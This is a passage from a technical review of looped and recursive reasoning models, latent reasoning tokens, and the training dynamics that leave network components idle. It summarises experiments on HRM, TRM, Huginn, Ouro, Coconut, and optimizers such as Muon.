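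The rounds made a much larger difference. Raising their maximum number from one to two added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but run with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and run with one. Jolicoeur-Martineau puts the whole gain from deep supervision at 20 points, from 19 to 39 percent, so roughly three-quarters of it remained when the model ran only one round. This is probably because each training round starts from a different half-finished state, so the network learns to improve many kinds of draft, including the blank one it begins with.

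Jolicoeur-Martineau then reduced HRM to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 5 to 7 million parameters. For a puzzle x it keeps a draft answer y and a working state z, and updates them by

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

One round repeats this sequence three times. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, TRM solved 87.4 percent of the puzzles, compared with 55.0 percent for HRM. A version of TRM with two repetitions and two updates of z in each solved 73.7 percent, but it also sent gradients back through fewer calls, so the drop can't be attributed to fewer passes alone. When Jolicoeur-Martineau kept every call and sent gradients only through the last update of each state, accuracy fell to 56.5 percent. On this task, shortening the gradient's path lowered accuracy more than reducing the number of calls did.

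Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined when a released TRM reaches its answers. It solved 38.25 percent of 400 puzzles after the first recursion step and 40.50 percent after the fourth, the last one it had trained with, so the later steps added nine puzzles. Continuing to six steps changed nothing. Voting added far more. The standard procedure runs the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with rotated grids or exchanged colors, and submits the most common answer. This scored 40.00 percent, 10.75 points more than the 29.25 percent from a single run on the unaltered puzzle.

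Roye-Azar and colleagues conclude that the recursion is effectively shallow. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because each step's score already includes the voting, which may correct some errors that later steps would otherwise fix. The paper also doesn't explain how its four steps relate to TRM's nested loops, so the first step may already contain many network calls.

ARC-AGI-1 may be a poor test of recursion for these models because they see a puzzle's example pairs only during training. When they answer, they receive just the new grid and a learned vector that identifies the puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced this vector with another puzzle's, the model solved nothing. ARC Prize found that HRM still scored 31 percent when trained only on the test puzzles' examples. The model apparently learns each puzzle's rule during training, and applying it may take very few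 passes, whereas a new Sudoku has to be solved from scratch.

### Where recursion helps

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained HRM and TRM on six kinds of problem, alongside their own recursive model and a transformer without recursion. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers on five of them. In the arithmetic task, the model sees the numbers and the result of a calculation and must fill in the missing operators. The "larger results" lie outside the range seen in training. In the Game of Life task, the model must predict the state of a grid after a simple rule is applied a given number of times.

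| Task | No recursion | HRM | TRM | Their model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 98.4 |
| Mazes | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Arithmetic | 78.5 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| Arithmetic, larger results | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 71.2 |
| Game of Life | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 66.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1, one attempt | 30.8 | 32.0 | 40.0 | 53.0 |

Recursion helped enormously on Sudoku and mazes, but HRM barely beat the ordinary transformer on ARC-AGI-1. HRM and TRM did no better than the transformer on Game of Life, even though the game applies one rule repeatedly and should suit a recursive model, so being able to repeat a step doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a useful one.

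Much of this seems to depend on how the model is trained. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained eight versions of their model on arithmetic with the same passes and the same starting seed, varying only which passes received gradients. One version scored 96.3 percent on problems with ordinary results and 71.2 percent on problems with larger ones, while another scored 99.6 and 17.9 percent. Both sent gradients through the same number of passes, so it mattered which passes received them. Each version was trained only once, but the 53-point gap on larger results is unlikely to be chance.

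A direct test of the two-level structure compared one shared network with two separate ones of the same total size. The separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and Game of Life, the shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and there was almost no difference on arithmetic. Running the finished model for more rounds than it had trained with helped most on arithmetic and Sudoku, and little on the other tasks. This doesn't mean the usual rounds do nothing on those other tasks, since a maze solver may need all 16 rounds and gain nothing from a 17th.

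Earlier studies disagree about whether two states are necessary. Several found that one was enough, but in Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests a single state lowered Sudoku accuracy from 87.4 to 71.9 percent. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer an explanation. Their plain single-state model solved 99 percent of its training puzzles but only 55 percent of new ones, so it had the capacity to fit the task and was memorizing. They then made the state change gradually, by

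s ← (1 − a) · s + a · f(Norm(s) + x)

where the rate a runs from 1 for the fastest entries of s to 1/49 for the slowest, and the model reads its answer only from the slower half. This solved 91.2 percent at the end of training. TRM, with the same number of parameters and network calls, ended at 77.3 percent and reached 88.3 at its best. With a single rate for all entries, the new model solved 81.9 percent. Having fast and slow parts evidently helps, but they don't have to be separate states or separate networks, and much of the benefit is that they discourage memorization during training.

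The same model also gives the clearest evidence that repeated rounds can improve a trained model's answers. It was trained with up to 16 rounds and, with its weights unchanged, solved 85.1 percent of the test Sudokus in 8 rounds, 91.2 in 16, 94.8 in 32 and 96.7 in 64. TRM gained barely two points from its later steps on ARC-AGI-1, so even among closely related models, repetition can help a lot on one task and very little on another.

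### When another pass changes nothing

A looped language model usually has a few ordinary layers at each end and a shared block in the middle. If z is the block's state and x the text, each pass computes

zᵣ₊₁ = F(zᵣ; x)

with the same F every time. A fixed point is a state z* that a pass returns unchanged:

F(z*; x) = z*

If F(z; x) = 0.5z + x and x = 3, the first four passes starting from z = 0 give 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. The values approach the fixed point 6, since 0.5 · 6 + 3 = 6. The first pass changes the state by 3, and the eleventh changes it by about 0.003.

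Once the state reaches a fixed point, every later pass has the same weights, text and state as the one before it, so it must produce the same result. These passes therefore add nothing to the answer, which may come entirely from the passes before convergence, but they still count toward the architectural limits on unwritten reasoning. The same argument doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer, because a layer that changes nothing may be followed by a layer with different weights that changes a great deal.

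Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measure convergence by the relative change in a token's vector h:

ρ = ‖hᵣ − hᵣ₋₁‖ / ‖hᵣ₋₁‖

A token counts as converged once ρ stays below 2 percent for all remaining observed passes. In Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, tokens in the same text converge after different numbers of passes, and a later token can converge before an earlier one.

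Not every looped model converges. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them for up to 128 passes on grade-school math problems. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model all approached fixed points quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

The layers inside a converged block keep changing the state. Blayney and colleagues found that each layer settles at its own fixed point, so the state goes through the same cycle on every pass. If three layers change a number by +2, +1 and −3, the block returns exactly what it received, although every layer was active. Activity statistics for single layers would not show that the pass as a whole has no effect.

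Input injection, which feeds the original text representation into every pass, helps explain the difference between models. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama use it, but Ouro doesn't. Blayney and colleagues directly set how much of the old state each pass carried over in a small version of Parcae. With a factor of 0.25, predictions stayed good far beyond the 16 passes that training allowed. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse once the model ran for more passes than in training.

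### Do the passes before convergence do anything?

Repeated passes do add computation in Huginn. Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers to answer easy science questions from the model's internal vectors, and their accuracy rose steeply over about the first ten passes before leveling off. Ouro's passes also seem to differ from one another. Huang and colleagues cite a test that replaced the keys and values stored on each pass with those from the last pass. Ouro's math accuracy collapsed, while Huginn's barely changed.

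*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) tracked convergence token by token in a small looped model trained with a random number of passes, usually around eight. The model's loss fell from 3.80 with one pass to 3.20 with eight, then stayed flat up to 32. The divergence between the predictions of successive passes, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.39 at the second pass to 0.0005 at the eighth and 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. Half of the tokens had converged by about the sixth pass, but one in ten was still changing at the eighth. Spaces converged first and content words last.

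Logan saved computation by freezing each token once its prediction stopped changing. This matched the quality of eight passes with an average of 4.94. More than a third of the passes were therefore unnecessary, but which ones depended on the token. Logan also trained a small classifier to predict when to stop, but it needed 7.99 passes for the same quality.

The fall from 3.80 to 3.20 probably overstates how much the extra passes help. Under Logan's sampling rule, only about one training step in 2,500 used a single pass, so the model had almost no training at producing an answer after one. In a smaller experiment, a model that always trained with four passes had a loss of 1.97 with four, 6.01 with one and 2.50 with sixteen. Much of the penalty for running too few passes can therefore come from using a number the model wasn't trained on. Logan also found that a model trained with about four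 passes stopped improving at four, and one trained with about eight stopped at eight. These models differed in size and data, but the pattern suggests that the point where a model stops improving depends partly on the number of passes used in training, and not only on how much computation the text requires.

Huang and colleagues skipped most of the passes that a looped model makes while reading a prompt. They trained a lightweight network to predict the final state, then ran a single real pass to refine the prediction. The looped model still generated its answers in the usual way. Average benchmark scores fell by between 1.0 and 4.5 points. The repeated passes over a prompt therefore seem to lead to a state that a smaller computation can mostly find directly, once there is a trained looped model to learn from.

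### What is one more pass worth?

Measuring what looping adds requires comparing a looped model with a separately trained ordinary one, because the looped model's weights have adapted to looping. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models in which every token went through 20 layers. In the ordinary models, all 20 were distinct. In the looped models, two layers at each end ran once, and a shared block ran two, four or eight times to supply the remaining 16. Models of the same width therefore used about the same computation per token, but the looped ones had fewer parameters.

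They fitted the loss L to the formula

L = E + A · (N_once + rᵠ · N_loop)⁻ᵅ + B · D⁻ᵝ

where N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_loop the number in the shared block, r the number of passes and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures the value of repetition. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If it were 0, the extra passes would be worthless. The fit gave 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

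For example, an ordinary model might have 1 billion parameters in 20 layers. The four-pass version has 8 distinct layers, four that run once and four in the shared block, for about 410 million parameters including the input injection. Since 4 to the power 0.46 is 1.89, its effective size is (4 + 1.89 · 4) / 20, or 58 percent of the original. It should therefore perform like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, while needing about as much compute to train as the one with a billion.

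Schwethelm and colleagues summarize this by saying that a pass is worth roughly half a distinct block. That average includes the first pass, which an ordinary model has too. The value of the repeats alone is lower, and it falls as their number grows:

| Passes | The shared block counts as | Average value of each repeat, in distinct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 blocks | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.89 blocks | 0.30 |
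| 8 | 2.60 blocks | 0.23 |

Repeated passes add capacity, but much less than distinct layers using the same amount of computation. The gap did not close with scale over the range tested. At about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment, the four-pass model's loss was still 0.061 higher than the ordinary model's, in line with the smaller runs.

The exponent φ depends on how the loop is designed and trained. When Schwethelm and colleagues gave the shared block two parallel residual streams, mixed anew on each pass, φ rose to 0.65, and four passes counted as about 2.5 blocks. They didn't give the ordinary models a similar improvement, so part of the rise may not come from looping. Sending gradients back through only the later half of the passes, a common way to save computation, lowered φ from 0.45 to 0.38. The loss still fell, because the saved computation allowed training on about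 30 percent more text. Someone who looked only at the loss would conclude that the loop had improved, even though each pass had become less valuable.

Huang and colleagues found that the same shortcut encourages convergence. They trained models with exactly five passes and then ran them with 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25 percent when gradients had gone through all five passes during training, but by at most 2 percent when they had gone through only the last two. Early passes that receive no direct gradient may learn less, and a model that does less on each pass could settle more easily. That would connect the two results, but nobody has tested it. When Huang and colleagues varied the number of passes during training and sent gradients through at least the last four, the loss of quality nearly vanished.

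Loss on ordinary text may also be the wrong measure if looping mainly helps with reasoning. On factual questions, Schwethelm and colleagues' ordinary models beat the looped ones at every amount of computation tested, which makes sense because repeating a layer gives the model no extra room to store facts. In reading comprehension, models with two or four passes did about as well as ordinary ones. Neither kind was consistently better on math word problems or simple reasoning tasks, but the models were small and not very good at either. Earlier work they cite found that looped models matched or beat ordinary ones on reasoning with the same amount of computation, so it remains unclear whether looping helps with reasoning.

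### Reasoning steps that never become words

When a language model reasons in writing, it picks a token at each step and reads that token back in as its next input. Coconut instead uses the vector from the last layer directly as the next input, so a series of these vectors, or "thoughts", replaces the written solution. In principle, a thought can hold more information than a word. If the next step could equally well be to add or to divide, a model reasoning in writing has to pick one, but a vector might represent both.

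Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested whether answers depend on the thoughts by exchanging them between questions. They trained four models to use five thoughts each and, for comparison, to reason in writing. They then replaced the thoughts or written reasoning for each question with those from another question. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The last column shows the percentage of questions on which exchanging thoughts changed the model's answer.

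| Model | Written, own | Written, exchanged | Thoughts, own | Thoughts, exchanged | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

Exchanging the written reasoning ruined accuracy, while exchanging the thoughts lowered it by at most 3.4 points. Exchanging the thoughts did change up to 23 percent of the answers, but the changes helped about as often as they hurt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model does the reasoning and the thoughts are little more than placeholders.

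The contrast with written reasoning is less striking than it looks, because a written solution to another question probably ends with that question's answer, which the model can copy. MMLU is also a lenient test, since a model can recall many of the answers without any intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues had trained the thoughts on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles where each conclusion depends on earlier ones. Swapping thoughts between those puzzles would have been a fairer test.

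A second experiment shifted the vectors of either the thoughts or the written tokens in a direction meant to change how a model responds to harmful requests. In the two Llama models, this worked at least half the time with written reasoning and at most 5 percent of the time with thoughts. In Qwen, it worked 11.9 percent of the time with written reasoning and 9.6 percent with thoughts, so the two were almost equally hard to steer on this test.

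### Hidden thoughts in chess

Kshirsagar (2026) asked in *The Weight of Silence* whether reinforcement learning makes a model depend more on its thoughts. Kshirsagar first taught Qwen3-14B to explain chess moves in five written sections, then replaced the sections with thoughts one at a time, and finally rewarded the model for good legal moves. During the last stage, the share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 percent, but the quality of the moves did not improve.

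Kshirsagar then interfered with the thoughts before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing them with one fixed vector, or with random noise of the same size, made no measurable difference. Removing them altogether slightly reduced performance, and a test of the final model on ten times as many positions confirmed this small drop. Setting the thoughts to zero left only 1 percent of moves legal before reinforcement learning and 9 percent after it.

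The model plays almost normally without the thoughts, so it can't depend on what they contain. Most of the collapse under zeroing must therefore come from the zeros themselves, which never appeared as input in training. As with a constant gate, testing only by zeroing would have made the thoughts look indispensable.

Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement lies in the model's weights, and that latent reasoning mainly shapes those weights during training. The first claim follows from the interventions, at least for legal moves. The second needs a comparison with a model that received the same reward without any reasoning steps, written or hidden, which the study's four training stages don't include. Such a model might have learned to play legally just as well. A player can also check whether a move is legal without planning ahead, so any benefit from exploring several lines of play in latent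 reasoning might appear only in the quality of the moves, which stayed flat.

These results cover an exam that rewards recall and a chess model that didn't learn to choose better moves, so they don't establish that hidden thoughts never compute anything. The 2024 paper that introduced Coconut reported better accuracy on some reasoning tests, most clearly on tasks that require planning, and described behavior resembling a search through several options at once. But the training stages can also raise scores, just as most of the benefit of HRM's rounds came from training. Swapping the thoughts between problems on those planning tasks would show whether the finished model uses them.

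## Why does training settle on solutions that use few parts?

A network with two weights is enough to show how training can leave a working part almost idle. Suppose two routes together produce the output

f = 2a² + b²

where a and b are weights. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − f)². Either route could supply the whole output, the first with a² = 0.5 and the second with b² = 1. Every mixture with 2a² + b² = 1 also has a loss of zero, so the loss gives no reason to end at one of these solutions and not another.

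Gradient descent with very small steps, which theorists call gradient flow, changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = 4a(1 − f)

db/dt = 2b(1 − f)

Relative to its own size, a always grows twice as fast as b. If both weights start at s, then log(a/s) is always twice log(b/s), so

b/s = √(a/s), which gives b² = s · a

Training stops when f reaches 1. Substituting s · a for b² turns this condition into 2a² + s · a = 1, and its positive solution is

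a = (√(s² + 8) − s) / 4

The second route supplies a third of the output at the start, whether s is 0.01 or 0.5. From s = 0.01, a ends at 0.705 and the second route's share falls to 0.7 percent. From s = 0.5, a ends at 0.593 and the share is still about 30 percent.

The second route stays small because the first one removes the error that would have trained it. Starting from s = 0.01, b would have to grow 100-fold to remove the error alone, but it has grown only 8.4-fold when the error reaches zero. The starting size matters because a difference in growth rates compounds. From 0.01, a has to grow about 70-fold, and by then it is much larger than b. From 0.5, it grows by only 19 percent, so the gap stays small. Hybrid models that bypass linear attention and routers that favor a few experts show a similar pattern.

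Real networks have millions of parts and are trained with noisy gradients and other optimizers. Researchers have proposed several more general explanations, but each depends on assumptions that large language models may not meet.

### Recruiting units one at a time

A network that starts with small weights can spend a long time near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes training as moving from one saddle to the next. Near each saddle, the network computes roughly the best function it can with a few units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. It then starts using one or a few more, and the loss drops quickly until the network nears the next saddle. This is one form of simplicity bias,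 the tendency of training to find simple solutions first and often to stop there.

Part of the argument holds for networks of any depth. If two units have the same weights, they receive the same gradient and stay identical throughout training. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, its gradient is usually zero too. These are the duplicate and disconnected units of the small tanh network described at the beginning. A network that starts exactly in such a configuration can never use its spare units, and one that starts nearby can use them only after small differences have grown.

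How the differences grow depends on the kind of unit. In a two-layer linear network, all neurons grow together along the strongest direction in the data. If two directions have strengths s₁ > s₂ and the weights start at a small scale ε, the weaker direction has reached only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the stronger one reaches a size of 1. With ε = 0.01 and s₂ half of s₁, that is 0.1. In the two-route example, which follows the same law, the growth rates also differ by a factor of two, and b ended at 0.084.

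Heads in a simplified form of attention without the softmax behave differently, because a head's growth rate rises with its own size. The simplest equation of this kind is

dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

Suppose two heads start at 0.02 and 0.01. At t = 49, the first has reached 1 and the second is still below 0.02, so the first head's lead has grown from twofold to 51-fold.

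This difference resembles counts from trained models, in which many neurons are active but redundant and many heads are silent. In a linear layer, a hundred neurons can all be active yet compute no more than one would, because their weights all point in the same direction. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues derive the growth patterns only for two-layer networks with small starting weights. Large random starting weights generally remove the waits, and two-layer tanh networks probably don't go from saddle to saddle even with small ones. Many deep networks in the simulations learned in stages, but Zhang and colleagues offer only a conjecture about why.

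Two other studies extend the theory to deep nonlinear networks, mainly for the first wait. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) prove in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the fastest escape from the saddle at zero makes the deeper layers nearly rank-one, so that each passes on essentially a single direction. The effect is weak at ordinary depths because the strongest direction's lead over the next grows only as the fourth root of the layer's position, reaching a factor of 2 at layer 16. They conjecture that later saddles add further directions.

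Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long a network takes to leave the first saddle. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at a normal scale, the time grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2 and as 1/ε^(r − 2) for larger r. With ε = 0.01, a network with four layers starting at the small scale therefore takes roughly a hundred times as long as one with three. Training ends when the computing budget runs out, so the network will lack anything it has not begun to learn by then. Rawal and DeWeese also found that networks with a single output number are an exception to learning one feature at a time, because several features leave the first saddle together.

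### Noise that removes neurons

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every step is noisy. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) argues that this noise pulls training toward simpler networks, in which some neurons have vanished or become identical.

The noise in a neuron's weights shrinks as the weights approach zero, so near zero it multiplies them by random factors rather than adding random amounts. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the weight averaged over many runs grows. But in a typical run the two factors occur about equally often, and each pair multiplies the weight by 0.9. After 100 steps, the typical weight has fallen to about half a percent of its starting value.

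For a single weight, Chen and colleagues prove that zero attracts the weight if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero and D″(0) measures how quickly the noise strengthens away from zero. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If L″(0) is −1, zero is a local maximum, and gradient descent without noise would move away from it. With D″(0) above 2, the noise brings the weight back anyway. For a single neuron trained on noisy labels, the condition becomes a comparison of signal and noise:

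σ′(0) · ηζ² / 2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ²

Here σ′(0) is the slope of the activation function at zero, η is the learning rate and ζ is the amplitude of the label noise. The right-hand side is the signal, which measures how strongly the input predicts the label. With a slope of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a noise amplitude of 1, a neuron collapses if its signal is below 0.05.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10 percent of the largest in its layer, and grouped neurons with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, so much of the added width appears to have gone unused. Networks that spent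 longer at a high learning rate ended with fewer independent neurons and higher test accuracy, even though accuracy had stopped improving long before the rate was lowered.

Batch size fits the theory less well. Smaller batches add noise, so they should have the same effect as a higher learning rate, but changing the batch size had no simple effect on the number of independent neurons. A high learning rate may therefore simplify networks partly for reasons other than noise.

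Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found a smaller role for noise. In their deep linear networks, which were trained on new examples at every step, noise lengthened the stages of learning but didn't change their order. In their theory, training without label noise reaches the same final solution as gradient flow. They also cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues on convolutional networks and transformers, in which switching from high to low noise during training led to the same solution as low noise throughout. Language models are trained on much of their text only once or a few times, which is closer to using new examples at every step than to making many passes over CIFAR. But text also has plenty of label noise, since most sentences can continue in several ways, so collapse can't be ruled out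 in language models.

### Features that starve other features

Gradient starvation is a version of the two-route effect in classifiers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term. In one experiment, the researchers brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, and the network learned to classify by brightness alone.

With the usual loss for two classes, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suppose one feature alone has raised p from 0.5 to 0.993. Then 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so the network now learns any other feature from this example about 70 times more slowly. Unlike in the two-route example, the error never reaches zero, so the other features can keep improving slowly.

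*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that strengthening one feature can weaken the network's final response to another:

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

where s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their weights, with two classes and two coupled features. In the paper's simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden neurons had to separate two curved groups of points. A small shift in the data made it possible to separate them by horizontal position alone, with a narrow gap, and the network then ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and the Adam optimizer didn't change this. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs did, because it limits how confident the network can become through the first feature.

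Networks can rely almost entirely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained small networks on data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks still classified perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled, but fell to chance when the simple one was.

Training can starve a feature without leaving any part idle, since all 500 neurons can help measure horizontal position. Starvation explains why a component goes unused only if that component is the main carrier of the starved information. This may be true of a linear-attention route that is the only way to reach distant text.

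### What weight decay removes

In the two-route example, the second route stops growing but never shrinks. Weight decay changes this. Adding ½λ(a² + b²) to the loss gives

da/dt = 4a(1 − f) − λa

db/dt = 2b(1 − f) − λb

Once the first route has settled, the two terms in its equation balance and the remaining error is 1 − f = λ/4. Substituting this into the second equation gives db/dt = −½λb, so the second route decays toward zero. The remaining error is enough to maintain the more efficient route but not the other. The decay is slow. With λ = 0.01, b takes 139 units of time to halve, whereas the first route learns the task from s = 0.01 in about two units.

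Whether weight decay favors few parts depends on how many weights each route through the network multiplies together. Suppose a route multiplies k equal weights and outputs c. Weight decay penalizes the sum of its squared weights, which is k · c^(2/k). Splitting the output equally between two such routes multiplies this penalty by 2^(1 − 2/k). For k = 1, the split halves the penalty, so weight decay spreads the output across routes. For k = 2, as with the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron, the penalty stays the same, so duplicates can survive. For k = 4, the split raises the penalty by 41 percent, so weight decay concentrates the output in one route.

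Experiments and theory mostly support the idea that deep networks tend to use fewer directions. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which weight decay lowered the rank of weight matrices, first in linear networks and later in deeper ones. Bantzis and colleagues describe a similar result for very deep ReLU networks, where almost all layers have the same low rank and only a few near the input and output have a higher rank.

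Weight decay may also contribute to constant gates. When the input weights w of a gate σ(w·x + b) shrink to zero, the gate stays partly open, at σ(b) if b is exempt from the decay. If responding to the input lowers the loss too little to offset the penalty on w, the gate should drift toward a constant. Training the same gated model with and without weight decay would test this.

### The optimizer changes how many parts the network uses

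Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Some newer ones use Muon, which treats the gradient as a matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon sets every nonzero singular value of the update to 1, so the weights move as far along weak directions as along strong ones.

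Without averaging over recent steps, either optimizer reduces each gradient in the two-route example to its sign. Then a and b grow at the same speed, f = 3a², and the second route ends up producing a third of the output, even from a very small starting value. The second route therefore nearly disappears because of gradient descent, not because of the network itself.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports the same contrast in larger models. It proves that gradient flow learns the heads of a one-layer linear attention model one at a time, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once. In another experiment, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared a hidden layer and followed the same underlying rule, and the networks trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both optimizers fitted these perfectly. The SGD solution had a rank of about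 4, the number of directions the rule needs, and also worked on the other 35 combinations. The simplified Muon solution had a higher rank, and it memorized the training combinations and failed on the rest.

A small transformer with ordinary softmax attention behaved similarly. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. The SGD-trained model relied more on one head and did nearly as well on the new step as on the trained step of 2. The Muon-trained model used its heads more evenly and did poorly on the new step. Leaving capacity unused was an advantage on these tasks. However, Dragutinović and colleagues designed the tasks around a shared rule, and they say that their work doesn't answer questions about Muon at larger scale.

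Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, reach a conclusion more favorable to Muon, using more realistic models. They trained language models with 124 and 354 million parameters and measured effective rank, which is about k if the internal vectors vary equally in k directions. Averaged over the layers of the smaller model, it was 16.00 with Muon and 11.12 with Adam. The Muon models also predicted misspelled text better and performed better after fine-tuning. Both studies find that Muon spreads work over more directions, but they reach different conclusions about whether this helps. Their comparisons also differ, since Ruan and colleagues could not compare Muon with SGD, which trains language models poorly.

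Measurements of the weights agree with those of the internal vectors. In another 124-million-parameter model, *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that the weights' singular values had higher entropy with Muon than with AdamW, a version of Adam, at every checkpoint. The average difference of 0.38 corresponds to about 46 percent more directions in effective use. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also found that the singular values of the query, key and value weights were more even in a model trained with Muon.

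None of these measurements is a count of idle components, because later layers could ignore some of the additional directions. There is also no simple ranking of the optimizers. In Ruan and colleagues' image transformer, the effective rank was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam, although the two-route example suggests that Adam would use more directions than SGD.

### A bias that exists before training

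Part of the simplicity bias may come from the architecture. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated which functions appear most often among random weight settings that fit the training data. SGD was also most likely to find these functions. If most settings that fit the data compute a simple function, training can reach a simple function even if SGD itself has no bias toward simplicity.

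In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace much of this bias to the ReLU activation. They used an algorithm to design new activation functions for particular datasets. The new functions brought little benefit on image classification, but on regression and tabular data they did better than ReLU and led to more complex solutions.

A simple function can still use many parts, so this account doesn't by itself explain idle parts. In the two-route example, a point chosen at random on the curve 2a² + b² = 1 would on average take almost half its output from the second route. Only the path of training makes that route nearly idle. Schoots and colleagues found that the number of weights wide image networks need grows almost as fast as their width, which illustrates the same distinction.

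### How much of this applies to language models?

The best evidence from language models concerns the order in which they learn. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained a four-block transformer on Wikipedia text and tested it on artificial copies of the text that kept only interactions among a few tokens at a time. The model stopped improving on the simplest copies after about 60 passes through the data but kept improving on copies with more complex interactions. They also cite a study of the much larger Pythia models, which first learned how often single tokens occur and then how often pairs do.

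These results show that functions become more complex during training, but not that the models start using components one at a time. Only the optimizer studies measured how language models distribute computation across their components, and the largest of those models had 354 million parameters.

| Account | Networks covered by the proofs | Most realistic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | Two-layer networks, and the first wait in deeper ones | Order of learning in transformers, including Pythia |
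| Stochastic collapse | Single neurons and two-layer linear networks | VGG-16 and ResNet-18 |
| Gradient starvation | Very wide networks with two features | Image classifiers |
| Weight decay | Linear networks and some deeper ones | Deep ReLU networks |
| Optimizer effects | Linear networks and linear attention | Language models with up to 354 million parameters |

Xu followed larger models, with about a billion active parameters, in which some heads copied text early in training and later became sink heads. This doesn't fit recruitment well, because accounts in which training only adds units can't explain why a working head becomes inactive. Weight decay or competition from a better head could explain it, but the study didn't test either.

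### Spare parts may help training

A part that the finished network doesn't need may still have helped training find the solution. In the theory of attention heads, where dv/dt = v², the first wait lasts about 1/v(0), with v(0) being the largest starting value among the heads. The largest of 4 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the largest of 100 is about 2.5 above it. The wait with 100 heads is therefore typically less than half as long as with 4, even if the solution needs only one head. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, extra heads sped up learning in linear attention, while extra neurons in linear networks had little effect.

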